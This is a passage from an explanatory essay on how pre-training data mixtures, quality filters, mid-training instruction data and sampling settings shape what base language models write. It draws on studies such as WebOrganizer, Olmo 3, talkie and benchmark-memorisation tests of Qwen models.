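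The number of people who read a document is not one of the factors. A newspaper article with a million readers and a blog post with none both begin with c = 1. People copy popular text more often, but removing duplicates is meant to cancel that advantage. People who write a lot count for more than people who write little. A base model has also learned from a huge number of sites that hardly anyone visits. In the 200 billion tokens that Wettig and colleagues studied, 18,500 web domains had more than a thousand documents each, and 14.7 million had a thousand or fewer.

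### Tokens and documents

Developers normally set the mixture as shares of tokens, and the loss is also an average over tokens, so a long document has more influence on training than a short one. A source's share of the tokens can differ from its share of the documents, and this difference affects what a model writes.

In *OPEN-1B*, the program draws documents from a source with probability proportional to the source's share of tokens divided by its average document length. Suppose web pages make up 80% of the tokens and average 1,000 tokens each, while code files make up 10% and average 2,500. The rates are proportional to 80/1,000 and 10/2,500, so the program draws 20 web pages for every code file, although web pages account for only eight times as many tokens. A model that matches this distribution well should begin a web page 20 times as often as a code file when it starts from a blank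 document.

In the last step, packing, the program cuts the stream of joined documents into windows of fixed length, which is 4,096 tokens for OPEN-1B. Because the cuts ignore where documents begin and end, a 1,000-token page has about a 24% chance of being split between two windows. A 100,000-token book fills more than 24 windows, nearly all of which begin partway through the book.

A base model therefore trains on a lot of text that starts partway through a document, with no visible title or introduction. If a user supplies a prompt without a start token, the model may well treat it as the middle of a page. Token shares are then a better guide than document shares to where the prompt might come from, because a random position in the stream is more likely to fall inside a long document than a short one.

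OPEN-1B's model can also attend across document boundaries within a window. Consecutive documents are normally unrelated, so training encourages the model to ignore anything before an end-of-document token. GPT-3 used the same arrangement with windows half as long.

When the sampling weights change during training, as they did for Motif 3, there is no single training distribution. The formula can describe the mixture at one moment or the average over the whole run.

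### Blogs, shops and comment sections

To find out what web text consists of, Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which sorts pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial. They had Llama models label about a million pages, trained two small classifiers to imitate the labels, and ran the classifiers on all 200 billion tokens. They also calculated how the share of each topic and format changes when a quality filter selects about 30 billion of these tokens.

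| Format | Rules and deduplication only | With FineWeb-Edu filter | With DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge article (such as Wikipedia) | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
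| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| FAQ page | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Before quality filtering, the typical page is a personal blog post or a product page. News articles are less common than product pages.

The DCLM filter removes nearly all text from product pages. The 30 billion tokens it selects are about 15% of the corpus, so the shares imply that it keeps around 4% of the text on product pages, 22% in comment sections and almost half on question-and-answer forums. One would expect this pattern from a classifier trained to recognise Reddit explanations and answered instructions.

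These shares serve as p(k), the prior probability of each kind of page, when a model infers what kind of page a prompt comes from. Suppose a prompt would fit equally well on a product page and in a comment section. With the unfiltered shares, the odds are 11.5 to 8.3, or about 1.4 to 1, in favour of the product page. After the DCLM filter, they are 12.4 to 2.8, or about 4.4 to 1, in favour of the comment section. The filter therefore shifts the odds for the same prompt by a factor of about six.

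Questions and answers are scarce in all three columns. The two formats devoted to them make up 1.2% of the text before quality filtering, 1.7% with the FineWeb-Edu filter and 3.5% with the DCLM filter. Even then, most pages that contain a question belong to other formats. These percentages also leave out answers in comment sections, tutorials and customer support pages. WebOrganizer has no category for worksheets or exam papers, so we can't tell from it how common lists of questions without answers are.

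The smaller percentages in the table are less certain than they look. On pages where the large Llama model labeled the format with high confidence, the small classifier's labels matched about 92% of the time on average and 80.5% of the time for the hardest format. That check left out about a fifth of pages because their format was not clear enough.

The filters also change the mix of topics. Science and technology rises from 4.1% of the text to 15.8% with the FineWeb-Edu filter and to 8.4% with the DCLM filter. Entertainment falls from 8.1% to 1.6% with the FineWeb-Edu filter but rises slightly, to 8.8%, with the DCLM filter. A base model trained on FineWeb-Edu should therefore write more like a textbook, and less often about films and games, than one trained on DCLM-Baseline.

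Wettig and colleagues also trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a formula to the results to predict which mixture would score best on a particular test. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, the predicted best mixture raised academic writing from 2.7% to 16.8%. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a short description, it raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2%. Both mixtures differ greatly from the web, and the best training distribution depends on what the developer plans to measure.

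### How far a filter moves the model

Changing the training text should change the model's predictions. Wettig and colleagues checked this by training models of about 1.4 billion parameters on roughly 29 billion tokens each. They tested each model on held-out pages from the corpus without quality filtering.

| Training text | Perplexity on the unfiltered pages | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|---|
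| Random pages from the corpus | 12.1 | 51.6% |
| Pages chosen by the DCLM filter | 14.0 | 55.1% |
| Pages chosen by the FineWeb-Edu filter | 14.7 | 54.2% |

The models trained on filtered text answered more test questions correctly than the baseline but were worse at predicting ordinary web pages. On a geometric average, they gave the actual next token about 14% less probability than the baseline did with the DCLM filter and 18% less with the FineWeb-Edu filter. Their losses were higher by 0.15 and 0.19 nats per token. All three models were tested on the same pages, so the entropy term is the same for each, and the whole difference in loss is extra divergence from the unfiltered web.

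This seems to be the most direct evidence that a base model imitates its training distribution and not the web in general. The filtered models can't simply be weaker, since they did better on the tests. The experiment probably also understates the difference from the raw web, because the "unfiltered" pages had already passed the rules and had copies removed.

To test how much of the change the topic and format shares can explain, the researchers chose pages at random but matched the shares that each filter produces. Perplexity rose only to 12.5 with the DCLM shares and 12.9 with the FineWeb-Edu shares, so most of the shift must come from which blog posts or comments the filters keep within each category. A table of formats can show that comment sections have become more common, but not that the remaining comments have become more like explanations.

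### How bad is a typical training document?

Andrej Karpathy has said that the text is still poor even after this cleaning. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described a random document from a leading lab's pre-training set as "total garbage", mentioning stock tickers and symbols, and said that text like a Wall Street Journal article is "extremely rare". He added that the average example contains factual mistakes and nonsense, and that he was surprised training on it works at all.

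Karpathy has worked at OpenAI, so his remark deserves some weight, but he gave no figures and did not say which dataset he meant. It seems to describe the raw crawl better than the filtered public datasets. Li and colleagues also name stock tickers and error messages as common junk in web text, and say that simple rules can remove much of it. In WebOrganizer's corpus, spam and advertisements make up 2.2% of the text left after those rules, and news articles make up 9.0%. A page can still pass every rule and be dull, wrong or badly written, so the remark is useful to anyone who pictures the training text as a library.

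### Whose writing is missing

Language is the most obvious gap. The datasets behind WebOrganizer and DCLM-Baseline are English collections, so the language step removes most text written in other languages. Statistical filters can have the same effect without any rule about language. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a filter that discards documents whose words are unusually common or rare for the corpus. When they added Chinese Wikipedia text to an English corpus at 1% of its size, the filter classed nearly all of the Chinese text as noise. When the share of Chinese was large enough, the filter began to treat it as valid text.

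Seo and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a few scattered pages. For a base model's users, it means languages with little text online may disappear from the distribution.

Collections in other languages can have a very different mix of documents. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese corpus of about 20 billion tokens that is 73% web text, 24% legal and legislative documents and 3% Wikipedia. Legal text is overrepresented relative to what Brazilians write because the developers wanted only openly licensed sources, and the legal documents were in the public domain. A base model trained on this corpus should be much more likely to continue a prompt as a statute than one trained on DCLM-Baseline.

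Filters also remove some groups' writing more than others'. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites an audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues, which found that the filtering disproportionately excluded text associated with minorities. C4's list of forbidden words is a likely cause, since a word can be an insult on one page and an ordinary description on another. Wettig and colleagues cite Lucy and colleagues, who used website owners' self-descriptions to measure which regions and occupations quality filters favour. A classifier that looks for one style of explanation will discard text written in other styles, even when it is just as informative.

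### What developers disclose

Outsiders can make measurements like these only for public datasets, and for most well-known models they have to guess. Islam and Zaman used 24 yes-or-no criteria to check what developers had published about pre-training for 41 models or groups of models. Of the 41, 27 were open-weight, which means that anyone can download the parameters but not necessarily the training data.

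For 23 of the 27 open-weight entries, the developers adequately disclosed how much data they had used. Only two entries met the criterion for disclosing the mix of languages, and none met the criterion for the mix of subject areas. Partial information earned no credit, so developers who failed a criterion may still have disclosed something. Disclosure was much better among the 14 projects that also release their data or code, but only three of those met the subject criterion.

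Newer models are not always better documented. Meta's report on the first Llama listed its data sources and the share of each. Its later Llama reports describe broad categories instead, although the Llama 3.1 report gives more detail about how the developers cleaned the text. The scores of successive DeepSeek models fell from 6 to 3 out of 24.

The audit did not cover closed models. Islam and Zaman cite a study by Xu and Mustafaraj, who found that OpenAI's documentation of successive GPT models became clearer about limitations and more opaque about development. Researchers can infer the mixture indirectly, for example from a model's tokenizer or the text it generates, but these methods give only rough estimates.

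Meta has not published the list of sources used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the model that turned "Why is the sky blue?" into an exhibition advertisement. Judging from public datasets, its training text probably contained many blogs and a fair number of product pages, but nobody outside Meta can check how often such a question was followed by an advertisement.

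## Do current base models still behave this way?

Some base models still behave this way, but not all do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models the same 500 maths questions with no other text in the prompt. The three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family answered every time. The other three answered less often, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, the largest of them, answered least often.

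GPT-3's list of moon-landing requests is therefore no longer a reliable guide to how a base model will respond to a question. The likely reason is that developers now include a lot of pre-training text in which an answer directly follows a question.

### Six models and 500 questions

The researchers ran the test because DeepSeek had just made a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on example conversations. In this kind of training, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. A base model that always responded to a problem by writing more problems would earn no rewards and learn nothing.

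The questions came from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The six models were Qwen2.5-7B, two Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 685 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output answered the question, correctly or not, or just continued the text.

The team then repeated the test with two templates. The R1 template describes, in ordinary English, a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks it over and answers. The other is Qwen's own chat template, with an instruction to reason step by step. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template, as expected if the description makes an answer a likely next line. The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template. Liu and colleagues took DeepSeek-V3-Base's low answer rate as a sign that it is "a nearly pure base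 model".

Even when a template got DeepSeek-V3-Base to answer, it could write text that reads more like online role-play than a solution manual. In the middle of a problem about Pascal's triangle, it inserted a stage direction for an awkward silence, then remarked that it was overthinking and started again.

A rate of 100% on these questions does not imply the same rate on others. A competition problem is complete, has a single correct answer and often appears online next to a solution. Other requests contain weaker hints about what comes next. The base version of Qwen3-8B, from the generation after Qwen2.5, missed the point of Cheng and colleagues' prompt about Clara.

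### Better scores without a template

Liu and colleagues also tested the accuracy of the two specialised Qwen models on five sets of maths problems. They always took the most likely next token and cut off each output at 3,000 tokens. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Text around the question | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
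| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

People traditionally get a base model to answer a question by showing it worked examples first. Here, the question alone beat a prompt with four examples by about 60% for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one.

The score of 0.0 is striking because the R1 template made the Llama and DeepSeek models answer more often. On MATH-500, one of the five sets, the 7B model solved 69.0% of the problems with no template but none with the R1 template, so it was able to do much of the mathematics. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between model and template, which reinforcement learning can later repair. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the model reasoned badly or failed to present an answer that the marking program could find.

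Alibaba had disclosed that the pre-training data for Qwen2.5-Math included question-and-answer pairs of the kind used to train chat models. To explain the Qwen results, the researchers suggest that Alibaba may have joined each question to its answer as continuous text, with no chat markers between them. The model would then have learned that a bare question is the first half of a document whose second half is the answer. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiments show that the models answer bare questions and score best that way, but not which documents they learned this from.

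In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) also blame the training text. They say that Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions because Alibaba used so much synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, in pre-training. They didn't test this explanation either, but they measured a large gap between families. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.3% on six maths tests, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 10.6% even with a simpler prompt. They used the simpler prompt because complicated ones had made training unstable for models that were poor at following instructions. The two smallest Qwen2.5 models needed it too, so the family doesn't follow instructions equally well at every size.

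### Joined text or remembered problems?

Qwen2.5 might also do well on old benchmarks because the problems were in its training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving base models only the beginning of each problem. A model that wasn't trained on a problem should rarely complete it word for word.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
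|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures are the share of problems whose remaining text each model reproduced exactly after seeing the first 60%. AIME is a yearly American math competition, so its 2024 and 2025 problems should be similar in style. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed a fifth of the 2024 set but none of the 2025 set, a difference that is hard to explain by mathematical skill. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each one.

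In one example, both models continued the prompt "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" as a document. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the original problem, solved it and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different problem about divisors, added five multiple-choice options and picked one, producing a plausible exam page.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer Qwen model, Qwen3-8B, but finds no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo models.

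This weakens the evidence that the scores provide for the joined-text hypothesis. Wu and colleagues confirmed that Qwen's chat template sharply lowers its base models' accuracy on MATH-500, but a template could do that by disrupting either recall or reasoning. The 500 questions in the answering test also came from MATH, in their case from its training portion, which had been public for years.

The two explanations also overlap. Wu and colleagues suspect that the leaked problems came from sources such as GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems with their solutions. Like chat data, these files pair questions with answers. The main difference is that a model trained on competition solutions should learn to answer competition problems, while chat data covers all sorts of requests.

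Memorisation can't fully explain why Qwen2.5 answers questions, because the model also answers questions that nobody had written before. Wu and colleagues generated thousands of random arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 20 steps. Without a template, the Qwen2.5 models did best on three-step expressions and got gradually worse on longer ones, which looks like real calculation with accumulating errors. However, each problem began with an instruction to work step by step and put the result in a box, which is a stronger cue to answer than a bare question.

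A decisive test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions and answers, keeping each question with its answer for one copy and separating them for the other, and then count how often each copy answers new questions on many subjects. Outsiders can't settle the matter for Qwen by inspecting its training text, because Alibaba has not released it.

### Base models of 2026

Qwen2.5 dates from 2024. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison of base models, from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. It focuses on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search function. A tool call has to follow an exact format, which one would expect a model to learn only in post-training.

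In one experiment, eight base models received the chat template of their post-trained versions. On a test with several rounds of tool calls, six scored zero, even with 32 attempts at each task. The exceptions were the two Qwen3.5 base models. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 25.9% of attempts, compared with 58.9% for its post-trained version, and the 35-billion-parameter model succeeded on 18.9%, compared with 69.8%.

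These two base models must have been trained on tool calls in something like this format before post-training began. Size doesn't explain the result, since Qwen2.5-32B scored zero despite being eight times as large as the smaller Qwen3.5 model. The change seems to have come between two generations of the same family, and the most obvious possible cause is the training mixture.

The six models that scored zero could still work with a chat template. On ACEBench, another tool-use test, the eight base models averaged 44.2% with the same templates, and none scored below 15%. ACEBench supplies its own instructions for each category of task, which presumably gave the models enough information about the format.

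Older behaviors also remain. Oh and colleagues had to stop their base models at fixed strings of text because the models would otherwise keep writing and invent the tool's reply. The Qwen3.5 base models also often wrote a short introduction before calling the tool, which is more typical of an assistant.

By contrast, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a much smaller model, produced gibberish when its prompt used the chat template. The paper concludes that the chat format comes from post-training. That may be true of this model, but Qwen3.5's tool calls show that it isn't true of base models in general.

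The same paper also compared the vocabulary of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and its post-trained version on introspective questions. The base model received these as plain text after an instruction to answer. It used the word "experience" in 15% of its outputs, compared with 35% for the post-trained model. "Philosophy" appeared in 34% of the post-trained model's outputs and in fewer than 9% of the base model's, which was too few for the method to measure reliably. A base model can therefore respond to a question without sounding much like an assistant. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, which differed between the two models.

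### Instructions inside pre-training

Developers can add answers to pre-training data, usually during mid-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists every source in a mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens. It also gives the number of documents, so we can calculate each source's share of the tokens and of the documents.

| Kind of text | Share of tokens | Share of documents |
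|---|---|---|
| Web pages and academic PDFs | 32.4% | 10.6% |
| Code | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% | 14.9% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1% | 6.9% |

Reasoning traces are long texts in which a model works through a problem before answering it. Together with the instructions and the questions and answers, they make up 28% of the tokens. Much of the synthetic mathematics also consists of problems with solutions.

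By number of documents, the mixture looks even less like the web. More than half of the documents are synthetic questions and answers, because these are short. The largest set contains 101 million items averaging about 58 tokens each, enough for a multiple-choice question and its answer. A model that matched this mixture and started from a blank document would write a quiz item far more often than a web page.

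The instructions include conversations from Tülu 3, a dataset the institute had built for post-training. The developers removed the chat markers and joined the messages with blank lines, a format they chose after comparing it with special tokens in small trial runs. This is essentially what Liu and colleagues suspect Alibaba of doing. It shows that a serious developer had tested the practice and found it useful, though not that Alibaba did it.

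Another of the mathematics sets starts from the 7,500 training problems in MATH, which is also the source of the questions in the answering test. For each problem, the developers generated 100 similar ones with solutions in code and discussions in conversational English. A base model trained on this set would be likely to answer a competition problem presented on its own, however it handled other questions.

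The effect on a base model should follow from the mixture formula used earlier for bare questions. In the worked example, there was a 10% chance after one question that the page was one with answers, and an answer came next about 18% of the time. Question-and-answer forums and FAQ pages made up 1.2% of WebOrganizer's text before quality filtering and 3.5% after the DataComp-LM filter. Instructions and synthetic questions and answers make up 20% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mixture, about 17 times the unfiltered share and 6 times the filtered share.

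Suppose, then, that the weight of pages with answers rises tenfold and the other kinds keep their weights. The total weight goes from 1.0 to 1.9, and the chance that an answer comes next becomes

(0.40 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 1.00 × 0.90) / 1.9 ≈ 0.52

The chance of another question falls from 46% to 26%. The model would go from usually not answering to answering about half the time, with no change in its knowledge. In this example, extra pages of the same kind could not raise that rate above 90%, because an answer follows the question on only 90% of them. A rate near 100% requires documents in which an answer almost always comes next, such as instruction data.

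The developers planned about 6 trillion tokens for the main stage, 60 times as many as for mid-training. Mid-training can still have a large influence because it comes near the end, when each update adjusts what the model has already learned towards the current mixture. *Olmo 3* cites research suggesting that models memorise most strongly towards the end of training. Averaging the data mixture over the full run would therefore understate the influence of the mid-training documents.

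The developers say they included instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. They would have had an incentive to add questions and answers even without plans to build an assistant, because most tests of base models consist of questions. In a small trial, replacing half of the web text with the multiple-choice items raised the score on the MMLU exam by 3 points.

Developers also reuse public mixtures from other groups. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate model whose developers used the Olmo 3 mid-training mixture. They trained three versions with slightly different selections of science and reasoning text, then averaged the parameters. One institute's decision to join conversations with blank lines can therefore affect base models that other groups release.

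### Web pages rewritten as questions and answers

A developer can also get questions and answers by having a model rewrite ordinary pages. For the largest set of multiple-choice items in *Olmo 3*, GPT-4o-mini turned Reddit posts and comments on academic subjects into questions in seven formats. For another set, a Qwen model wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. The developers also used 5 billion of the 487 billion tokens available in a collection of synthetic questions and answers made from web pages. They rejected the collection's other kinds of rewriting, such as summaries and lists of facts, because natural web text gave better results.

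Rewriting changes the form of a page more than its subject. An encyclopedia article on the Moon may contain no questions, but a rewritten version can include the question of when people first landed there, with the date on the next line. The facts are the same, but the model trains on another example of a question followed directly by its answer.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes the practice on a much larger scale. The company DatologyAI made synthetic text for this model, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web pages. Its methods included turning pages into question-and-answer pairs, making the tone more like a teacher's and reorganising the content. The full pool held 20 trillion tokens, so rewritten web text could have made up about a third of it. The report doesn't specify how much of the rewritten text was in question-and-answer form.

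The training data included this text well before mid-training. According to the report, all three phases of training used the same basic mixture, with more mathematics and code in the later ones. A developer can therefore leave out instruction data and still train a model on a large number of answered questions.

It is also harder to say that such a model imitates internet documents, because the rewritten page never existed on the web and its wording comes from another model. Only its content, and perhaps its general subject, comes from something a person published.

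### Text that chatbots wrote

Developers may also collect assistant-like text without meaning to. People have been publishing chatbot output since late 2022, and a crawler saves it along with everything else. Li and colleagues left out crawls made after 2022 for this reason, but a developer who wants recent facts can't do the same.

The problem affects researchers who need text from a model with no trace of an assistant. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) includes davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as a relatively "clean" example. It says that for newer base models such as Llama and Mistral, training on the output of other models "cannot be excluded". This warning does not establish how much of that output they were trained on.

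Chatbot text in the training data can affect a base model in two ways. A page that reproduces a ChatGPT conversation contains a request followed by a reply, so training on it makes the model more likely to follow a similar request with a reply. An article that someone generated with ChatGPT and posted under their own name usually omits the request, so it can teach the model the assistant's style, such as frequent use of lists, without teaching it to answer questions.

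The quality filter can increase both effects. Olmo 3's developers began with the DataComp-LM filter's positive examples and added UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of conversations with chatbots. Web pages that resemble such conversations should then score higher and appear more often in the final mixture. This could happen even if chatbot text were rare in the original crawl.

This contribution is much harder to measure than the others. A developer knows how many instructions it added and how many pages it had a model rewrite, but it generally doesn't know who or what wrote a page in a crawl. If a base model trained on recent web text answers like an assistant, its behaviour alone is not enough to tell whether the developer mixed in such data deliberately or the crawl contained a few years of copied conversations.

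### Models without the added answers

One way to separate these causes is to release a model from before the developers added instruction data. The American company Arcee AI did this with Trinity Large, which has about 400 billion parameters. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* announces three versions from the same training run:

- TrueBase is a copy of the model after 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data.
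- Base is the model at the end of pre-training, after 17 trillion tokens.
- Preview has also had some light post-training and works as a chat model.

The announcement says that most models released as "base" were trained on some instruction data, and it presents TrueBase as an exception for researchers. Arcee AI's model card adds that the company saved TrueBase before it started lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers normally lower the rate towards the end of training, often while also introducing their best text.

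TrueBase was trained without instruction data, but its training data probably included synthetic answers. Rewritten web pages were in the mixture from the start, and TrueBase was trained on 10 trillion tokens, more than half of the full run. If it answered a bare question, that would show that explicit instruction data was not necessary, but not that ordinary web pages were enough.

Comparing TrueBase with Base would be informative, but it would not isolate a single cause either. Base was trained on another 7 trillion tokens, with more code and mathematics, and went through the reduction in learning rate. Any of these differences could change how it continues a question. The announcement includes no results for such a comparison.

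A more radical approach is to train on text from before the web and chatbots existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a base model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. FAQ pages, forum threads and model conversations did not exist then, so all three routes should be closed.

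Some later text got past the filter for anachronisms, for example through wrong dates or modern introductions to old books, so the model knows some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. But a few stray modern pages are unlikely to include many chatbot conversations, so this leak matters less for testing whether the model answers questions than for testing what a person in 1930 could have known.

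The team also trained a second model on FineWeb, with the same architecture and the same amount of computing. Both base models are available for controlled comparisons on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. One could give both the same thousand questions on subjects people already discussed in 1930 and count how many each model answers. *Introducing talkie* reports tests of knowledge, language and coding, but not this one.

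Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of chatbot text. The twin also learned from forums, FAQ pages and advertisements, and its training text is much cleaner than old documents full of scanning errors. In the team's experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. If the twin answered more often, either the web's page formats or the cleaner text could be responsible. A third model, trained on web pages from before late 2022, would help separate the effect of ordinary web formats from that of chatbot writing.

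Levine and colleagues' method for making talkie conversational shows how much a modern assistant depends on modern text. They couldn't use standard instruction data without teaching the model modern facts and manners, so they took their first examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old books with a regular structure. Then they used Claude models to judge talkie's replies and to hold conversations with it. After this training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in numbered lists, like a website article, although its pre-training text was from before 1931.

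### A stage of training

*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, uses the usual definition of the term, which counts mid-training as part of pre-training. By that definition, Trinity's TrueBase and Base are both base models. So are talkie, which was trained on pre-1931 print, and Qwen3.5, which can already call tools in a chat template.

The name "base model" refers to a stage of training, and the model's behaviour depends on the documents the developer used up to that point. A model trained on millions of questions followed by answers is still predicting the next token when it answers one, and it may be matching its training distribution more closely than a model that replies with four more questions.

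For the same reason, a claim about how base models behave should specify the model and, where possible, its mid-training mixture. Karpathy's statement that base models do not answer questions could be nearly right about an early checkpoint and wrong about a later one from the same run, even before post-training begins.

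## How closely does the model's writing match its training text?

No real model matches its training distribution exactly, and the loss doesn't show how the model's writing differs from human text. Researchers can find these differences by comparing samples of the model's writing with text written by people.

### Starting from a blank document

When a base model is prompted with only a start token, the prompt doesn't determine the kind of document it generates or the contents. If the model matched its training distribution, a large sample of these documents would contain blog posts, code files and quiz items in the same proportions as the text sampled during training. Anyone with the model's parameters can run this test, so it is attractive for studying models whose developers have not disclosed their data.

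A base model's most likely text can be a poor guide to the rest of its training data. In 2024, the most likely text from the base version of Llama 3 8B was an arithmetic problem with three options, followed by the right answer and an end-of-document token. For the base version of Mistral, it was a list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma. These texts may be weak evidence that Meta trained on a lot of quiz items, perhaps from instruction data, or that Mistral's developers trained on a lot of travel sites. JetMoE's developers had said that they added instruction data late in pre-training, but the model's most likely text was the opening of an ordinary C program.

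Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But its probability is still less than one in a billion trillion, so in practice it never comes up. There are so many sequences with roughly 60 heads that one of them nearly always does. The number of heads is between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

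Documents work the same way. An arithmetic problem written to a template is short and has few surprising tokens, so one such problem can be more likely than any single blog post. Blog posts as a group could still be a thousand times as common, with their probability spread over a huge number of different posts. Finding the share of each kind requires drawing many samples at temperature 1 and counting them.

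### Thirty-six neutral openings

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, drew 16,000 texts from each of 16 models in four families, 256,000 in all. None of these were base models. Each text began with one of 36 openings chosen to suggest no subject, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." Some openings were only punctuation marks. The models received the opening as plain text, without a chat template, and continued it for up to 4,096 tokens. Another model then labelled each text with a subject.

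The model families differed widely in what they wrote about. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, together more than half of their output. The same two subjects accounted for 22.7% of Qwen's texts and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou think reflects heavy use of exam material in its training. DeepSeek wrote about religion 4.6% of the time, and GPT-OSS almost never did.

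These figures may not reflect each developer's pre-training mixture, because all 16 models had been through post-training. GPT-OSS models, for example, are reasoning models, and their developers presumably rewarded them for solving problems in mathematics and code, which could explain their preference for these subjects. The instruction-following and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B had very similar subject distributions, with a similarity of 0.93 (1 means identical). This suggests that pre-training matters, since the two versions probably started from the same base model, but they may also have shared some post-training data.

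The openings were not entirely neutral either. "This article presents" and similar phrases led to more medicine and biology, while the conversational openings led to more mathematics and programming. This is expected if a model uses any prompt as evidence about the page. Averaging over 36 openings is therefore not equivalent to sampling with no prompt.

How often a model writes about a subject is also a poor measure of its ability in that subject. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, but it does not seem to be worse than the other model families on legal tests.

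### What the sampling settings change

Kwon and Zou used temperature 1 but also set top-p to 0.9. At each step, the program ranks the possible tokens, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and discards the rest. This removes many odd tokens, which usually makes the text read better.

Top-p changes the distribution of whole documents much more than it changes any single step. Suppose it removes 5% of the probability at each step. The chance that plain sampling would write 500 tokens without choosing any of the discarded ones would be 0.95 to the power of 500, or about one in 140 billion, so nearly every 500-token text from plain sampling would contain a token that top-p excludes.

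Temperature changes the probabilities of all tokens. The program raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares each probability. Probabilities of 60% and 40% become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. Rare options lose a much larger share of their probability. An option with a 5% chance against a single alternative drops to about 0.3%, so something that should appear once in 20 texts appears about once in 360.

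At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token, so it writes the same text every time and can't reproduce a distribution.

If the 60/40 split was correct, the sharper probabilities also raise the loss, just as the 90/10 model had a higher loss than the 70/30 one. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) finds that in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced the entropy of the generated text and increased the loss. People often prefer the resulting text, but it is less varied than what the base model learned to predict.

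### Loops

Sometimes a model repeats a phrase until it reaches its token limit. Kwon and Zou counted a text as looping if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared five or more times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. By this definition, 6.8% of the samples looped. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. In more than 96% of the looping samples, the repetition lasted until the token limit.

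The repeated phrases often look like scraps of training text. Llama repeated invitations to follow someone on Facebook and Instagram, like those at the end of a blog post. In one case the accounts were real. DeepSeek repeated a record containing a maths question labelled as coming from a human and a solution labelled as coming from "gpt", a format people use to store chatbot conversations. It may have memorised the record or made up a new one in the same format.

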